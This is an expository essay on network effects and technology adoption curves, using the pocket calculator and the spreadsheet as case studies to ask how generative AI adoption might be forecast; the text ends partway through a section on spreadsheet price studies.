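# Do single-user tools spread differently from networked technologies, and what does that mean for AI adoption forecasts?

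## How network effects could change the speed and extent of adoption

How a new product spreads may depend partly on whether it is useful to someone who is the only owner. A pocket calculator does sums as well for its first buyer as for its ten-millionth. A fax machine sends a copy of a page over a telephone line to another fax machine, so it is useless until somebody else has one. Similarly, Shy (2010) notes in *A Short Survey of Network Economics* that nobody would pay for email if no one else used it.

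A calculator is a single-user tool, meaning that its value to its owner does not depend on how many other people have one. All of that value is standalone value, which is what a product is worth to a user if nobody else has it. A fax machine is a networked technology with almost no standalone value, because its main use is to reach other people who have one. A network effect is the rise in a product's value to each user as the number of users grows.

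The idea that single-user tools spread quickly but stop short of universal use combines two claims that need separate arguments, since either could be true without the other. The speed claim is that people adopt single-user tools faster because no buyer has to wait for anyone else. The ceiling claim is that these tools level off at a lower share of possible users because people who get little from the tool itself gain no added reason to adopt it as others do. Both claims bear on forecasts of generative AI, the family of systems that produce text, images or code on request. A person can use a chatbot alone, much like a calculator, so a forecaster who relies on historical precedents has to decide whether calculators or fax machines are the better guide, and what that choice implies for the forecast.

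### Describing adoption

Plot the share of possible users who have a product against time and the line usually looks like a flattened S. Adoption is slow, then fast, then slow again as it nears a ceiling, the share at which it levels off. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted such S-curves to American farmers' use of hybrid seed corn, which yields more than the older varieties. Fitting a separate curve to each state and crop district allowed him to boil a long record down to three numbers per place: when adoption began, how steeply it rose and where it stopped. His curve was the logistic, which in its usual form is

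share adopting at time t = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, b is the slope, and m is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling. With b equal to 1 and time in years, adoption rises from 12 to 88 percent of the ceiling in four years. With b equal to 0.5, the same rise takes eight years.

Hybrid corn is close to being a single-user tool, since a farmer's yield does not depend on what the neighbours plant, and its record suggests caution about the ceiling claim. Griliches reported in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) that by 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted hybrids on nearly all their corn land. In the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the share had settled at roughly 30 to 60 percent. Yields there were low and variable, so hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated land. The product was the same in both places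 and had no network effect in either, but fewer farmers in the western areas stood to gain from it. Griliches added that a ceiling "is not unique or constant", because better hybrids or a better market for corn would move it.

The other standard formula comes from marketing. Frank Bass, in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), related the timing of a person's first purchase to the number of people who had already bought, and tested the idea on eleven consumer durables. In his model

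new adopters in a period = (p + q × N/M) × (M − N)

where M is the size of the market, N is the number who have already adopted, p is the chance that a remaining customer adopts regardless of what others have done, and q measures the extra push from existing adopters. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, in *The Bass Model*, work through a room temperature control unit with p = 0.1, q = 0.41 and a market of 16 million. Put into the formula, these values give sales of 1.6 million in the first year, then 2.0, 2.4 and 2.5 million, and a decline from the fifth year on. When q is smaller than p there is no such hump. Sales are highest at launch and fall from there, as with blockbuster films.

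Bass's formula assumes that everyone in the market eventually adopts, so the forecaster has to supply the ceiling, M, which the formula does not explain. Adoption also always starts as long as p is above zero, so the model cannot represent a network that never gets started. Lilien and colleagues warn that forecasts by analogy have a success bias for a related reason, which is that nearly all the past products used to set p and q succeeded.

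"Spreads fast" can also mean either a short time to takeoff, the point at which slow early growth turns rapid, or fast growth after it. A product can take a long time to reach takeoff and still spread very fast afterwards. Two other quantities are the ceiling on adoption and intensity of use, which is how often, or for what share of their working time, adopters use the product. Hybrid corn shows why intensity needs its own measure. Almost no farmer planted a whole crop with hybrid seed on the first try, so the share of farmers who had tried it was well above the share of land planted with it. A claim about network effects can be right about one of these quantities and wrong about another, and the claim about speed in particular conflates time to takeoff with speed after it.

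### Network effects and critical mass

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguish several sources of network effects. The effect is direct when the other users themselves make the product worth having, as with the telephone. Shy counts 45 possible pairs among ten subscribers, and an eleventh adds ten more. The effect is indirect when it works through complements. Someone choosing a personal computer cares how many others own a similar machine, because software firms write more programs for widely owned ones. Katz and Shapiro mention a milder, related effect in car repair, where foreign makes sold slowly at first in part because few garages knew how to service them.

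The size of a network depends on compatibility. Any stereo record plays on any maker's stereo phonograph, so owning an unpopular brand doesn't limit which records someone can play. Telex and cable, two old message services, were incompatible, so their users belonged to separate networks regardless of how many people used the services in total.

A product that depends wholly on direct network effects is hard to launch. Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, analyzed this problem in 1974 with a hypothetical video calling service in mind. *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* (Schmalensee, 2011) reprints his paper and illustrates its central idea with four people. Persons 1 and 2 badly want to talk to each other and to no one else, as do persons 3 and 4. If the price is low enough, there are four outcomes in which no one wants to change their decision: no one subscribes, only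 the first pair does, only the second pair does, or all four do. The same people facing the same price can therefore end up at zero or 100 percent adoption. In another of Rohlfs's examples, each person wants the service once three of their five main contacts have it. Both extremes are again possible, and people's tastes and the price are not enough to predict which will occur.

Critical mass is the smallest network size, above zero, that can sustain itself. Rohlfs took the price as given and asked how many subscribers a service needs before it grows unaided. Economides and Himmelberg (1994), in *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications*, used the term for the smallest network that could sustain itself at some price. The two sizes can differ widely, as a simple case shows.

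### A worked example

Suppose people differ in how much they could get out of a product. Let y be that amount, spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population, so that a tenth of people have a y above 0.9. Let n be the share of people who adopt. From here on, p is the price, not Bass's coefficient.

A person buys a single-user tool when y ≥ p, so the share who adopt is n = 1 − p. At a price of 0.3, 70 percent buy.

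If the product is a pure network good, its worth to a person is y multiplied by the share of people who have it, and the person buys when yn ≥ p. The buyer who is only just willing has y = p/n, and everyone with a higher y buys too, so n = 1 − p/n, or

n(1 − n) = p

Rohlfs uses the same example on a different scale. The left side of the equation peaks at 0.25, when half the population has joined, so no network can exist at a price above 0.25. At a price of 0.3, 70 percent of the population adopts the single-user tool and nobody adopts the network good.

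This happens even though the network good has potential customers. If the whole population had it, 70 percent would think it worth more than 0.3. But the other 30 percent would leave, which would make it worth less to those who stayed. Only 57 percent would then want to keep it, then 48, 37, 19 and finally nobody.

At a price of 0.09 the equation has two solutions above zero, 10 percent and 90 percent. The 90 percent network is stable and almost as large as the single-user tool's 91 percent. The 10 percent network is a tipping point. The service collapses if it starts with the most eager 9 percent of the population, but if it starts with the most eager 12 percent and people reconsider in rounds, it grows to 25 percent, then 64, then 86, and settles at 90. The critical mass in Rohlfs's sense is therefore 10 percent at this price. At a price of 0.16 it would be 20 percent, because a more expensive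 service needs more users before it is worth buying. The critical mass in Economides and Himmelberg's sense is 50 percent, the size of the network at the highest price that can support one.

### What this implies for speed

New electronic products usually get cheaper, and in the example sales of the two kinds of product respond differently as the price falls. The single-user tool gets its first buyers as soon as the price drops below 1, and each further cut adds a few more. The network good has no buyers until the price reaches 0.25, when three quarters of the population already own the single-user tool. Economides and Himmelberg write that one would never observe a small network of this kind, since there is either no market or one that is already substantial.

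Zero subscribers is an equilibrium at every price above zero, since nobody wants to be the only member. Economides and Himmelberg assumed, optimistically, that people would manage to coordinate on the largest network the price could support. Rohlfs did not. He argued that somebody has to push the service past its critical mass, by giving it free for a time to a well-chosen group or by setting a low introductory price and raising it as the network grows. He thought this might mean "ruinous (albeit temporary) promotional costs". Oren and Smith (1981) also distinguished the size a communication service needs to start up from the size it finally reaches.

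A network can be easier to start than the example suggests. The example treats every pair of people as equally likely to want contact, but people mostly communicate within small groups, and Rohlfs noted that a seller could build up a service one group at a time. Schmalensee sees that strategy in Facebook's launch, university by university. It also helps if people can leave cheaply. Bell's customers in the 1970s rented their equipment, so a subscriber needed to know only who was on the network that month. Someone buying a fax machine was making a longer commitment and had to guess who else would buy one, which was a further reason to wait.

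*Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2023) includes this kind of waiting in a model of SINPE, a payment app run by Costa Rica's central bank. In the model, each person's benefit from the app varies randomly over time, adopting it has a one-off cost, and people consider how many others will have it in the future. Many rationally wait for others to adopt first, so adoption is gradual, whereas a simpler model would have a sudden jump. If the starting number of users is below a certain level, one possible outcome is that no one else ever joins.

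There is a good theoretical case that network effects delay takeoff, but after takeoff they speed up growth. In the example, the network good that starts with 12 percent of the population passes 60 percent two rounds later, because each new member makes the next one easier to win. Economides and Himmelberg also find faster market growth in a more realistic model, with durable machines and steadily falling costs, and they used this prediction to estimate the strength of the network effect for American fax machines. Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, list both impeding and enhancing effects on speed among the topics that marketing researchers were studying. Single-user tools should therefore take off sooner, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to grow faster afterward.

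Testing this against history is hard because several different processes produce an S-curve. Peres and colleagues describe one in which buyers don't influence each other. If incomes follow their usual skewed distribution and the price falls, the number of people who can afford the product follows an S-curve. Word of mouth also produces an S-curve. Cabral's *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe* shows that sufficiently strong network effects make adoption jump from a low level to a high one. That jump also becomes an S-curve if people react with a short delay to the number of existing users. A Bass model fitted to any of these curves would give a respectable value for q, but q would mean something different in each case.

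Cabral suggests testing for network effects by looking at intensity of use. If people adopt at different times because they value the product differently, the heaviest users come first. Without network effects, average use per adopter then falls steadily as less keen users join. For a pure network good, average use rises at first, because early adopters gain more people to contact, and falls only later. If people instead adopt when they happen to hear of the product, early adopters are no keener than late ones, so average use stays flat without network effects and keeps rising with them. The test is useful in principle because the four cases have different patterns. It can require a long run of data, though, because a rise in average use that has not yet turned down suggests network effects but is consistent with either explanation of when people adopt.

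### What this implies for the ceiling

In the worked example, the single-user tool always ends up with more users than the network good: 70 percent against zero at a price of 0.3, and 91 percent against 90 percent at 0.09. This is the reverse of the ceiling claim. It happens because the example makes the two products equally valuable only when everyone has them, so the network good is worth less if anyone lacks it.

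The ceiling claim needs a different comparison, in which the network good also has value on its own. If a person values the product at y(1 + n), it is worth y to them when no one else has it and 2y when everyone does. People buy when y(1 + n) ≥ p, so adoption settles where 1 − n² = p. At a price of 0.3, about 84 percent adopt, against 70 percent for the single-user tool. Katz and Shapiro used a value of this additive type, a basic willingness to pay plus a term that grows with the network. With any value of this type, the ceiling cannot fall, because the network term makes the product worth more to some people and less to no one.

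Cabral wrote the value differently, as y((1 − λ) + λn), where λ is the share of the product's worth that depends on other users, so network value replaces standalone value. With λ at one half and the price at 0.3, about 63 percent adopt, fewer than would buy the single-user tool. If valuations are spread evenly, this mixed product has fewer adopters than the single-user tool at every price at which anyone buys either.

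Another case is a product that has little value on its own but much more when many people use it, with a value of y(0.5 + n). The table gives the share of the population that adopts each product, assuming adoption reaches the largest network that can sustain itself.

| Price | Single-user tool, y | Pure network good, yn | Network value added, y(1 + n) | Network value as a replacement, y(0.5 + 0.5n) | Weak alone, strong together, y(0.5 + n) |
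|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40% | 0 | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 70% | 0 | 84% | 63% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 87% | 71% | 81% |
| 0.09 | 91% | 90% | 95% | just under 91% | 94% |

In the column where network value is simply added, the networked product ends with higher adoption than the single-user tool, but it is also ahead at a price of 0.60, when both are still expensive. It has no slow start because its first buyer gets everything the single-user tool would have given. Alvarez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their model, where strengthening the network effect while leaving the standalone part unchanged raises the whole path of adoption, not only its end point. Simply adding network value therefore supports the claim that networked products reach a higher ceiling but contradicts the claim that they spread more slowly at first.

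Both are true only in a case like the last column. No one buys that product until the price falls to about 0.56, when a network of 25 percent of people becomes possible. By then 44 percent own the single-user tool. The two are equally common at a price of 0.5, and the networked product leads below that. This requires a product that is worth less than the single-user tool to someone who owns it alone, but more to a member of a large network.

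A technology whose main use is reaching other people who have it can't be worth much to its first owner, so it is reasonable to expect a delay before most networked technologies take off. Whether a networked technology is worth more to a member of a large network than a single-user tool depends on the particular products. For example, network effects alone don't determine whether an office in a fully connected world would value a fax machine more than a calculator. The speed claim, read as a claim about time to takeoff, therefore has firmer theoretical support than the ceiling claim.

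Some networked technologies may never take off, even late. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, each person acts once enough others have. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of research on abrupt change, stresses that in such a model, small changes in how thresholds vary across people can make the difference between full adoption and none.

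Networked technologies can reach a higher ceiling when their spread makes non-adopters worse off. All the models in the table leave this out because they assume that non-adopters get the same outcome however many others adopt, as Rohlfs did for non-subscribers. A supplier whose customers all start ordering by fax, for example, may find that they no longer telephone, and then buy a machine it would not otherwise have wanted. A networked technology can therefore spread to people who see no appeal in it, which a calculator has no comparable way of doing.

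## The pocket calculator

The pocket calculator is about as close to a pure single-user tool as any product, since it does not even depend on software that developers write only when many people own the machine. If the speed and ceiling claims are right, both effects should be easy to see here.

### From the desk to the pocket

The electronic calculator had a slow start before the pocket model appeared. Sharp introduced the first all-transistor desktop calculator in 1964. It weighed 55 pounds, cost $2,500 and could only add, subtract, multiply and divide. Most engineers stuck with slide rules, according to Invention & Technology's *How The Computer Got Into Your Pocket*.

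Patrick Haggerty, the president of Texas Instruments, wanted a consumer product that would show off his company's chips, so he asked for a calculator that would fit in a pocket and sell for less than $100. His engineers had a working prototype by the end of 1966, but the company could not mass-produce it because only a few of the chips on each silicon wafer came out free of errors, according to Technics History's *A Craving for Calculation* (2024). Hand-held models did not reach American buyers in any number until 1971. One of the first was Canon's Pocketronic, which grew out of the Texas Instruments project. The Old Calculator Museum dates it to February of that year.

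Meanwhile, electronic desk calculators were replacing electro-mechanical ones, in which a motor turned gears. The United States Tariff Commission's *Calculators, Typewriters, and Typewriter Parts* (1972) examined whether imports had cost factory workers in Elmira, New York, their jobs. It reports that Americans bought 228,000 calculators in 1967, and that electro-mechanical models made up 86 percent of the total value. In 1971 they bought 618,000, and electronic desk models alone made up 73 percent of the value. The Elmira plant, which had made electro-mechanical calculators since 1941, stopped making them that year. Offices had therefore largely switched to electronics before pocket models were common. These figures exclude adding machines that could not multiply, so they do not show how quickly those disappeared.

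### Prices and sales

The most complete series of calculator prices comes from the Washington Post reporter Reid (1982). *Plain Vanilla to Talking Machines* describes an architect who paid $1,500 for a four-function desk calculator in 1970. By 1982 an equivalent machine cost $9.95, although the price of durable goods in general had risen by about 150 percent.

Prices for pocket models started much lower and fell almost as fast. The first American-made one, from the Indiana firm Bowmar, sold for about $240 when it came out in late 1971 or early 1972, according to RF Cafe's *Calculators Get Smaller, Smarter and Cheaper*. By June 1972 the Tariff Commission had found an American calculator at $99.50 that had cost $150 or more six months earlier.

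Sales figures are patchier. The Commission withheld its count of hand-held models for 1971 to protect individual firms. If its total of 618,000 covers them, Americans bought fewer than 200,000 that year. But Commerce Department statistics show imports of 1.6 million calculators of all types in 1971, so even the starting point is uncertain. For 1973, Technics History gives worldwide sales of seven million pocket calculators. Creative Computing's *Statewide Pools May Not Yield Expected Results* (1976) includes an item on a study by the firm Creative Strategies, which also gave a figure of seven million, but for consumer models alone, with another 3.5 million business machines and 300,000 professional ones. Time magazine reported sales of about 12 million for 1974.

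| Year | Price of a basic four-function pocket model | Reported sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | $200 to $240 (Reid; RF Cafe) | No published count |
| 1972 | $100 by the end of the year (Reid) | 5 million in the US (Reid) |
| 1973 | $59 for a new Bowmar model (Technics History) | 10.8 million, including business and professional models (Creative Computing) |
| 1974 | $15 to $20 for the cheapest (Old Calculator Museum; Time) | 12 million (Time) |
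| 1976 | $25 (Reid) | No figure |
| 1978 | $15 (Reid) | No figure |
| 1980 | About $10 (Reid) | 26 to 30 million a year by the early 1980s, as replacements (Reid) |

The 1976 price is higher than the 1974 prices because Reid gives the price of an ordinary model, while the 1974 figures are for the cheapest models on sale, some of which lacked rechargeable batteries. Reid also writes that sales doubled year after year, but the counts in the table show a doubling only from 1972 to 1973. These counts come from the press and from trade studies that may not have covered the same countries or kinds of machine. No one appears to have published a continuous yearly series of sales or ownership, and the available points are too few and too different from one another to support an S-curve.

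The sales figures are still good enough to date the takeoff. Annual sales reached the millions within two years of hand-held models arriving on the American market, as expected if the speed claim is right. That was eight years after Sharp's desktop machine, but buyers were waiting for cheaper chips, not for other people to buy calculators.

Other buyers did affect the price, however. Technics History describes a cycle in which higher calculator sales paid for better chip production, which cut costs and raised sales again. By 1970, half of all chips of the fastest-growing type went into calculators, and Creative Strategies found that the average price of a calculator chip fell from $30 in 1970 to about $5 in 1974. Later buyers therefore benefited from earlier ones through economies of scale rather than a network effect. Anyone who could manage with pencil and paper for another year also had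 a good reason to wait, since the same machine would soon cost much less.

### How much of the speed came from price

Falling prices brought in new groups of buyers in turn. Technics History describes a first wave in 1971 and early 1972 of people who did arithmetic all day, such as building contractors, bankers, salespeople and shop owners, who could easily justify spending $100 or $200. Middle-class households followed as prices dropped, often buying calculators as birthday or Christmas presents. Bowmar aimed its $59 model at "housewives and students". Schools came next. The *Survey of the Use of Hand Held Calculators in Mathematics Classes* (1977), which questioned teachers in British Columbia, reports that many schools started buying class sets once the price fell below $20. This order matches the worked example for a single-user tool. It also matches Cabral's prediction that the heaviest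 users come first, although nobody seems to have measured average use per owner.

The slide rule is a sharper test, because a pocket machine that could replace it existed for years before most of its users could afford one. In February 1972 Hewlett-Packard launched the HP-35, which could do logarithms and trigonometry at a keystroke, for $395. *Slip Slidin' Away* (The Seattle Times, 1996) describes an engineering student who paid about $30 for a good slide rule and expected it to last his whole career. Hewlett-Packard had sold about 300,000 HP-35s by early 1975, according to a New Scientist report cited in a collectors' thread, *HP calculators sales volume* (Andres, 2019). That was a success for the company, but a small number compared with the millions of basic calculators.

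The International Slide Rule Museum dates the death of the slide rule to June 13, 1976, when Texas Instruments released the TI-30, a scientific calculator that cost $24.95, less than a comparable slide rule. Keuffel & Esser, the largest American maker, produced its last slide rule the following month, and its rival Pickett stopped a month after that. Following the Rules' *Years 1970-1979* lists the German makers Faber-Castell, Aristo and Nestler as ending production by 1977 or 1978.

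The slide rule survived for four years alongside a faster, more accurate pocket calculator, and its main American makers gave up within weeks of the price gap closing. Price probably determined how fast calculators replaced slide rules. The timing does not fit this explanation perfectly, because the American firms Dietzgen and Post had already left the business in 1972 and 1975, which suggests that demand was already weakening among people who could pay for an electronic replacement.

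Price cannot be the whole explanation, because a cheap product still needs a use. Everyone already knew what arithmetic was for, and the first pocket models did all that most buyers wanted. Makers could therefore use every improvement in chips to lower the price, whereas makers of a less finished product would have had to use some of those improvements to make it more useful. Fashion also helped. Technics History suggests that fad drove at least as many sales to ordinary households as practical need did, and Bass's formula would count such imitation in q. Because the price fell while the fashion spread, the calculator's history cannot show how much each contributed. Only a comparison across many products could show how much a falling price usually contributes.

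### Where ownership stopped

Around the end of 1974, one in ten Americans owned a calculator, according to a New York Times report that Technics History cites. This fits sales of nearly 28 million from 1972 to 1974, equal to about 13 percent of the population before allowing for breakages, second calculators and sales abroad.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal program that tests samples of American pupils, asked about calculators in its second mathematics assessment, in the 1977–78 school year. Suydam (1981), in *Using Calculators in Pre-College Education*, reports that 75 percent of 9-year-olds, 80 percent of 13-year-olds and 85 percent of 17-year-olds owned a calculator or had one they could use. Local surveys from about the same time vary more widely. In Missouri, 68 percent of the children questioned had access to one. In a Florida study, more than 90 percent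 of 220 households had at least one. In an Indiana study of 417 pupils, the share ranged from 79 percent of first graders to all of the sixth graders.

These percentages cannot be compared with the 10 percent for 1974 to measure growth. The 1974 figure is the share of people who owned a calculator, while these are shares of pupils who had access to one, perhaps a parent's. Manufacturers were also marketing to families with children in school. The surveys leave out workers and households without children, so the share of all adults who had a calculator in the late 1970s is unknown.

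Reid judged the American market "virtually saturated" by 1980 and cited industry figures showing more calculators than people within a decade of the first sale. Those figures are hard to reconcile with a 1975 Harvard Business School study, quoted in the Andres thread, in which an industry source expected saturation at 1 to 1.3 calculators per household and a working life of about three years. If Americans replaced 26 to 30 million calculators a year and each lasted three years, about 80 to 90 million were in use, or roughly one for each of the country's 80 million households. To have one for each of its 226 million people, calculators would have had to last about eight years. The industry figures may have counted every calculator ever sold, including those that were broken or no longer used.

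Even the lower estimate gives little support to a ceiling well below universal use. One calculator per household is enough for most families because people can share it. At least three quarters of pupils had access to one within six or seven years of pocket models going on sale, and prices were still falling. The ceiling also rose over time, much as Griliches found with hybrid corn. Calculators became so cheap, according to the Oxford Museum of the History of Science, that companies could give away credit-card-sized ones, and for many people the calculator is now a free smartphone app. People who would never have bought a calculator now carry one because it came with a device they wanted for other reasons, chiefly to reach other people. A single-user tool with a modest ceiling of its own can therefore become nearly universal as part of a networked technology.

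### Owning a calculator and using one

Ownership is a poor measure of how much people used their calculators. Apart from tax returns and checkbooks, ordinary households had no obvious use for one. Publishers saw an opportunity and brought out eight general books on pocket calculators in 1975 alone, including one on games and magic tricks. No survey from the period of how often adults used their calculators seems to have survived. An S-curve of ownership, if one existed, would probably overstate how much people used calculators in daily life.

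Computational Complexity (2026), a computer science blog, recalls that slide rules in mission control gave way to calculators in high school in under a decade. That fairly describes what pupils carried, but lessons changed much more slowly. In a 1979 survey of 194 Missouri teachers that Suydam summarizes, 84 percent thought children should have calculators available at school, but only 35 percent had used them in a mathematics class. The share who had used them ranged from 14 percent of primary teachers to 62 percent of senior high school teachers.

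The main worry was that children would not learn to calculate for themselves. A larger survey the same year found that 67 percent of educators, and 88 percent of parents and school board members, wanted pupils to learn pencil-and-paper methods before using a calculator. Half of the educators would allow one in a test, compared with 22 percent of the parents and board members. Suydam found little in the research to justify the fear. Pupils who learned with calculators did at least as well as others, even on tests where they had to work without them. Opposition was only part of the problem. Another 42 percent of the Missouri teachers said they would like to use calculators in class, but many knew few ways to teach with them, and suitable materials were scarce.

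Official encouragement did not close the gap quickly. The National Council of Teachers of Mathematics recommended in 1980 that all pupils have access to calculators throughout their schooling. In 1988 the College Board was still surveying college teachers on whether to allow them in its standardized tests (Kupin and Whittington, *A Survey of the Use of Hand Calculators and Microcomputers*, 1988). Two years later, according to *Calculators and Computers*, from the National Center for Education Statistics, teachers reported that 47 percent of fourth graders and 22 percent of eighth graders were never asked to use a calculator in mathematics class. By then, most children had been able to get a calculator for more than a decade.

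This looks like a delay for older pupils, but it became a lasting choice for younger ones. As late as 2009, about two thirds of fourth graders in large city schools told The Nation's Report Card that they never used a calculator in mathematics tests. Schools had had more than 30 years to get used to the device, and many had decided that young children should not use it in tests.

School rules also made the calculator a little less of a single-user tool than it was at home. Some tests banned calculators, and a teacher could hardly set work that required one until every pupil had one. Whether a pupil could use a calculator in class therefore depended partly on how many classmates had one, at least until prices fell far enough for the school to buy a set.

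## The spreadsheet

The spreadsheet began as an attempt to improve on the pocket calculator. Dan Bricklin was a student at Harvard Business School in 1978. At the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), he recalled a group exercise at the school for which he wrote a short computer program to do the calculations, but a friend with a programmable calculator got the answer first. Bricklin wanted something as immediate as the calculator that would also let him change one figure and see the effect on the rest. He and his friend Bob Frankston built VisiCalc, which went on sale in October 1979 for the Apple II, an early personal computer.

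A spreadsheet is a grid of cells, each holding a label, a number or a formula that refers to other cells. When the user changes a number, the program recalculates every figure that depends on it.

### Useful to one person

VisiCalc's first advertisement invited readers to ask what would happen if sales dropped 20 percent in March. Technics History's *The Useful Personal Computer* (2025) reports that before VisiCalc, employees of large firms sent requests for this kind of analysis to a data-processing department, and small businesses went without. A shop owner with the only copy of VisiCalc in town could answer the advertisement's question as well as anyone could later, when millions of people had spreadsheets. The program therefore had high standalone value for anyone who drew up budgets or forecasts.

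VisiCalc had much less to offer everyone else. Computer makers had been suggesting that families use their machines to balance checkbooks and file recipes, but a $15 calculator and a sheet of paper did most of that more easily than a $600 computer. In *The Creation and Destruction of VisiCalc*, its publisher, Dan Fylstra (2004), recalls that at first the team sometimes expected everyone with a personal computer to buy it and sometimes feared that nobody would, because it was too general for people to see a use for it. Calculator makers had not needed to explain arithmetic to their customers, but Fylstra's company, Personal Software, had to show people what VisiCalc could do. It wrote sample worksheets for budgeting, real estate and insurance, and supplied hundreds of computer stores with a demonstration that ran by itself.

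### From VisiCalc to Excel

Jennings, Fylstra's business partner, gives the earliest sales figures in *VisiCalc 1979*. He counts 1,293 copies sold in the last two weeks of October 1979 and about 7,600 by the end of March 1980. Monthly sales in that period peaked at 1,903 in January and fell to 687 by March, so VisiCalc did not take off at once. It sold about a million copies in its six years on the market, according to the reference publisher EBSCO.

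Lotus 1-2-3 quickly replaced VisiCalc. It came out for the IBM PC in January 1983 at $495, and added charts and database functions. It was outselling VisiCalc by that October, according to *Major Markets*, a book chapter on competition between software brands. Fylstra attributes this to a brilliant design, a marketing budget that was huge for the time, and a dispute between his company and VisiCalc's developers that ended in court. Lotus bought VisiCalc and withdrew it in 1985.

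Microsoft released Excel for the Apple Macintosh in 1985 and for IBM-compatible computers running Windows in late 1987. Reviewers soon preferred it to 1-2-3, although it ran slowly on the computers most people owned. Excel's share of sales rose steadily, helped by the success of Windows from 1990, until it overtook 1-2-3.

The surviving sales figures measure different things. The best source for the later years is Mayo and Young's master's thesis, *Product Strategies for Packaged Software* (1993), which uses estimates from two market research firms. The Wall Street Journal (2019) gives Lotus's early revenue.

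| Period | Documented sales |
|---|---|
| October 1979 to March 1980 | About 7,600 copies of VisiCalc (Jennings) |
| 1980 | $3.7 million, all Personal Software products (Technics History) |
| 1981 | $14 million, all Personal Software products (Technics History) |
| Lotus's first year of sales | $53 million (The Wall Street Journal) |
| Lotus's second year of sales | $156 million (The Wall Street Journal) |
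| 1991 | 4.9 million or 7.0 million spreadsheets of all brands, depending on the research firm (Mayo and Young) |

As with calculators, these figures are too patchy to support an S-curve. They suggest that takeoff came between 1981 and 1984, two to five years after the first copy went on sale, compared with two at most for the pocket calculator. Spreadsheet buyers needed a computer, not other spreadsheet users, and Americans had bought only about 724,000 personal computers by 1980. VisiCalc also needed 32 kilobytes of memory and a disk drive, which made the computer expensive. A single-user tool can therefore spread slowly because it depends on another product that few people own.

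A calculator that did the same job became far cheaper every year, but the list price of the leading spreadsheet rose from $99.95 for VisiCalc in 1979 to $250 by 1982 and $495 for 1-2-3. Sales grew anyway, because each program did more than the last and the computers that ran them were becoming better value. The price of memory alone fell by nearly three-quarters between 1977 and 1979. Spreadsheets became cheap only later. *Major Markets* estimates that the typical price a maker received fell by more than 80 percent between 1988 and 1997, to about $50.

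*Number Crunching without Programming* (Campbell-Kelly, 2007) reports that the spreadsheet had tens of millions of users by the end of the 1980s. Mayo and Young's largest estimates of the installed base are about 10 million units for a single product and nearly 17 million for all products that could exchange files with 1-2-3. They added up copies sold in earlier years, so somebody who bought two versions counts twice.

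### How spreadsheets sold computers

Most of the people Fylstra hoped to reach in 1979 did not own a computer. He recalls store owners realizing they could use VisiCalc to sell a complete Apple system. Jennings visited Tandy, whose TRS-80 competed with the Apple II, and found that some managers there had bought Apples to run VisiCalc. The Computer History Museum's *Dan Fylstra* (2004) credits the program with selling tens of thousands of Apple IIs.

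That is plausible, but it leaves most of the Apple II's early sales unexplained. Even if all of Personal Software's 1980 revenue came from VisiCalc and stores paid only half the $99.95 retail price, the company would have sold about 74,000 copies that year. Apple had already sold 130,000 machines by September, so VisiCalc was probably not the reason for most of those purchases. It may have had more influence later, as its sales grew. Much of the evidence for that influence comes from the people who published VisiCalc.

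Lotus 1-2-3 seems to have done the same for the IBM PC. Mayo and Young quote the newsletter publisher Jeffrey Tarter, who called it "the single biggest factor" in establishing that machine. They use the term "killer application" for a program so compelling that people buy the computer to run it.

A widely owned computer usually attracts software, but a killer application reverses this indirect network effect by attracting buyers to the computer. The Apple II was selling more slowly than Tandy's and Commodore's machines when Fylstra chose it for VisiCalc. He liked its memory, graphics and forthcoming disk drive, and he could reach its buyers through independent stores, whereas Tandy controlled its own. VisiCalc then increased the number of Apple II owners, which gave other software firms a reason to write for the machine. A program that is valuable to a lone user can in this way help a computer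 gain enough owners to attract other software.

### Adoption inside organizations

Most spreadsheet buyers were businesses, so how the program spread within firms matters as much as how many copies sold. Brancheau and Wetherbe (1990), in *The Adoption of Spreadsheet Software*, combined a field study with a historical analysis of the software's spread within organizations to find out whether diffusion theory holds for computing that employees do for themselves. The theory explains adoption by how news of an innovation passes between people. According to Karahanna and colleagues (1999), Brancheau and Wetherbe examined how computer departments and communication inside the firm influenced individuals' adoption and use of spreadsheets.

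Influence from colleagues is easy to mistake for a network effect. Suppose an accountant sees a colleague's spreadsheet, realizes what the program can do and buys a copy. The program would be worth just as much to the accountant if the colleague had never owned it, so the colleague only made the purchase happen sooner. If the accountant instead buys it to open the colleague's files, or because the colleague can help when something goes wrong, the program is worth more because someone else has it. Both kinds of influence happen in the same conversations, so evidence about who talked to whom is not enough to tell them apart.

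### Network effects in spreadsheet prices

Economists looked for network effects in prices instead. Mayo and Young list three reasons why a buyer might care what other people use. Owners of compatible spreadsheet programs can exchange data, choose from more ready-made templates and add-ons, and work on each other's spreadsheets without learning new commands. If buyers value these things, they should pay more for a program compatible with the most popular one.

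The difficulty is that popular products may also be better. The usual solution is a hedonic regression, which treats a product as a bundle of features and estimates how much each adds to the price. In simplified form, it is

log of price = constant + year effect + b₁ × feature 1 + b₂ × feature 2 + ...

where each feature is usually 1 if the product has it and 0 if not. The year effects pick up how far prices fall when features stay the same.

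*Hedonic price indexes for spreadsheets* (Gandal, 1994) relates the prices of spreadsheets for IBM-compatible computers to features such as graphs, the number of windows and the size of the largest worksheet. It uses 91 yearly observations from 1986 to 1991. In Gandal's preferred equation, a product compatible with Lotus files cost about 93 percent more than an otherwise similar incompatible one (a coefficient of 0.66, with price in logarithms). A link to outside databases added about 77 percent. The ability to connect users over an office network also raised the price, but mainly from 1989 on.

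Gandal had only list prices, so he checked whether discounts could explain the result. In a small sample, discounts averaged about 40 percent for both expensive and cheap products. A significant premium remained even when he assumed, unrealistically, that stores took 50 percent off every compatible product and 30 percent off the others.

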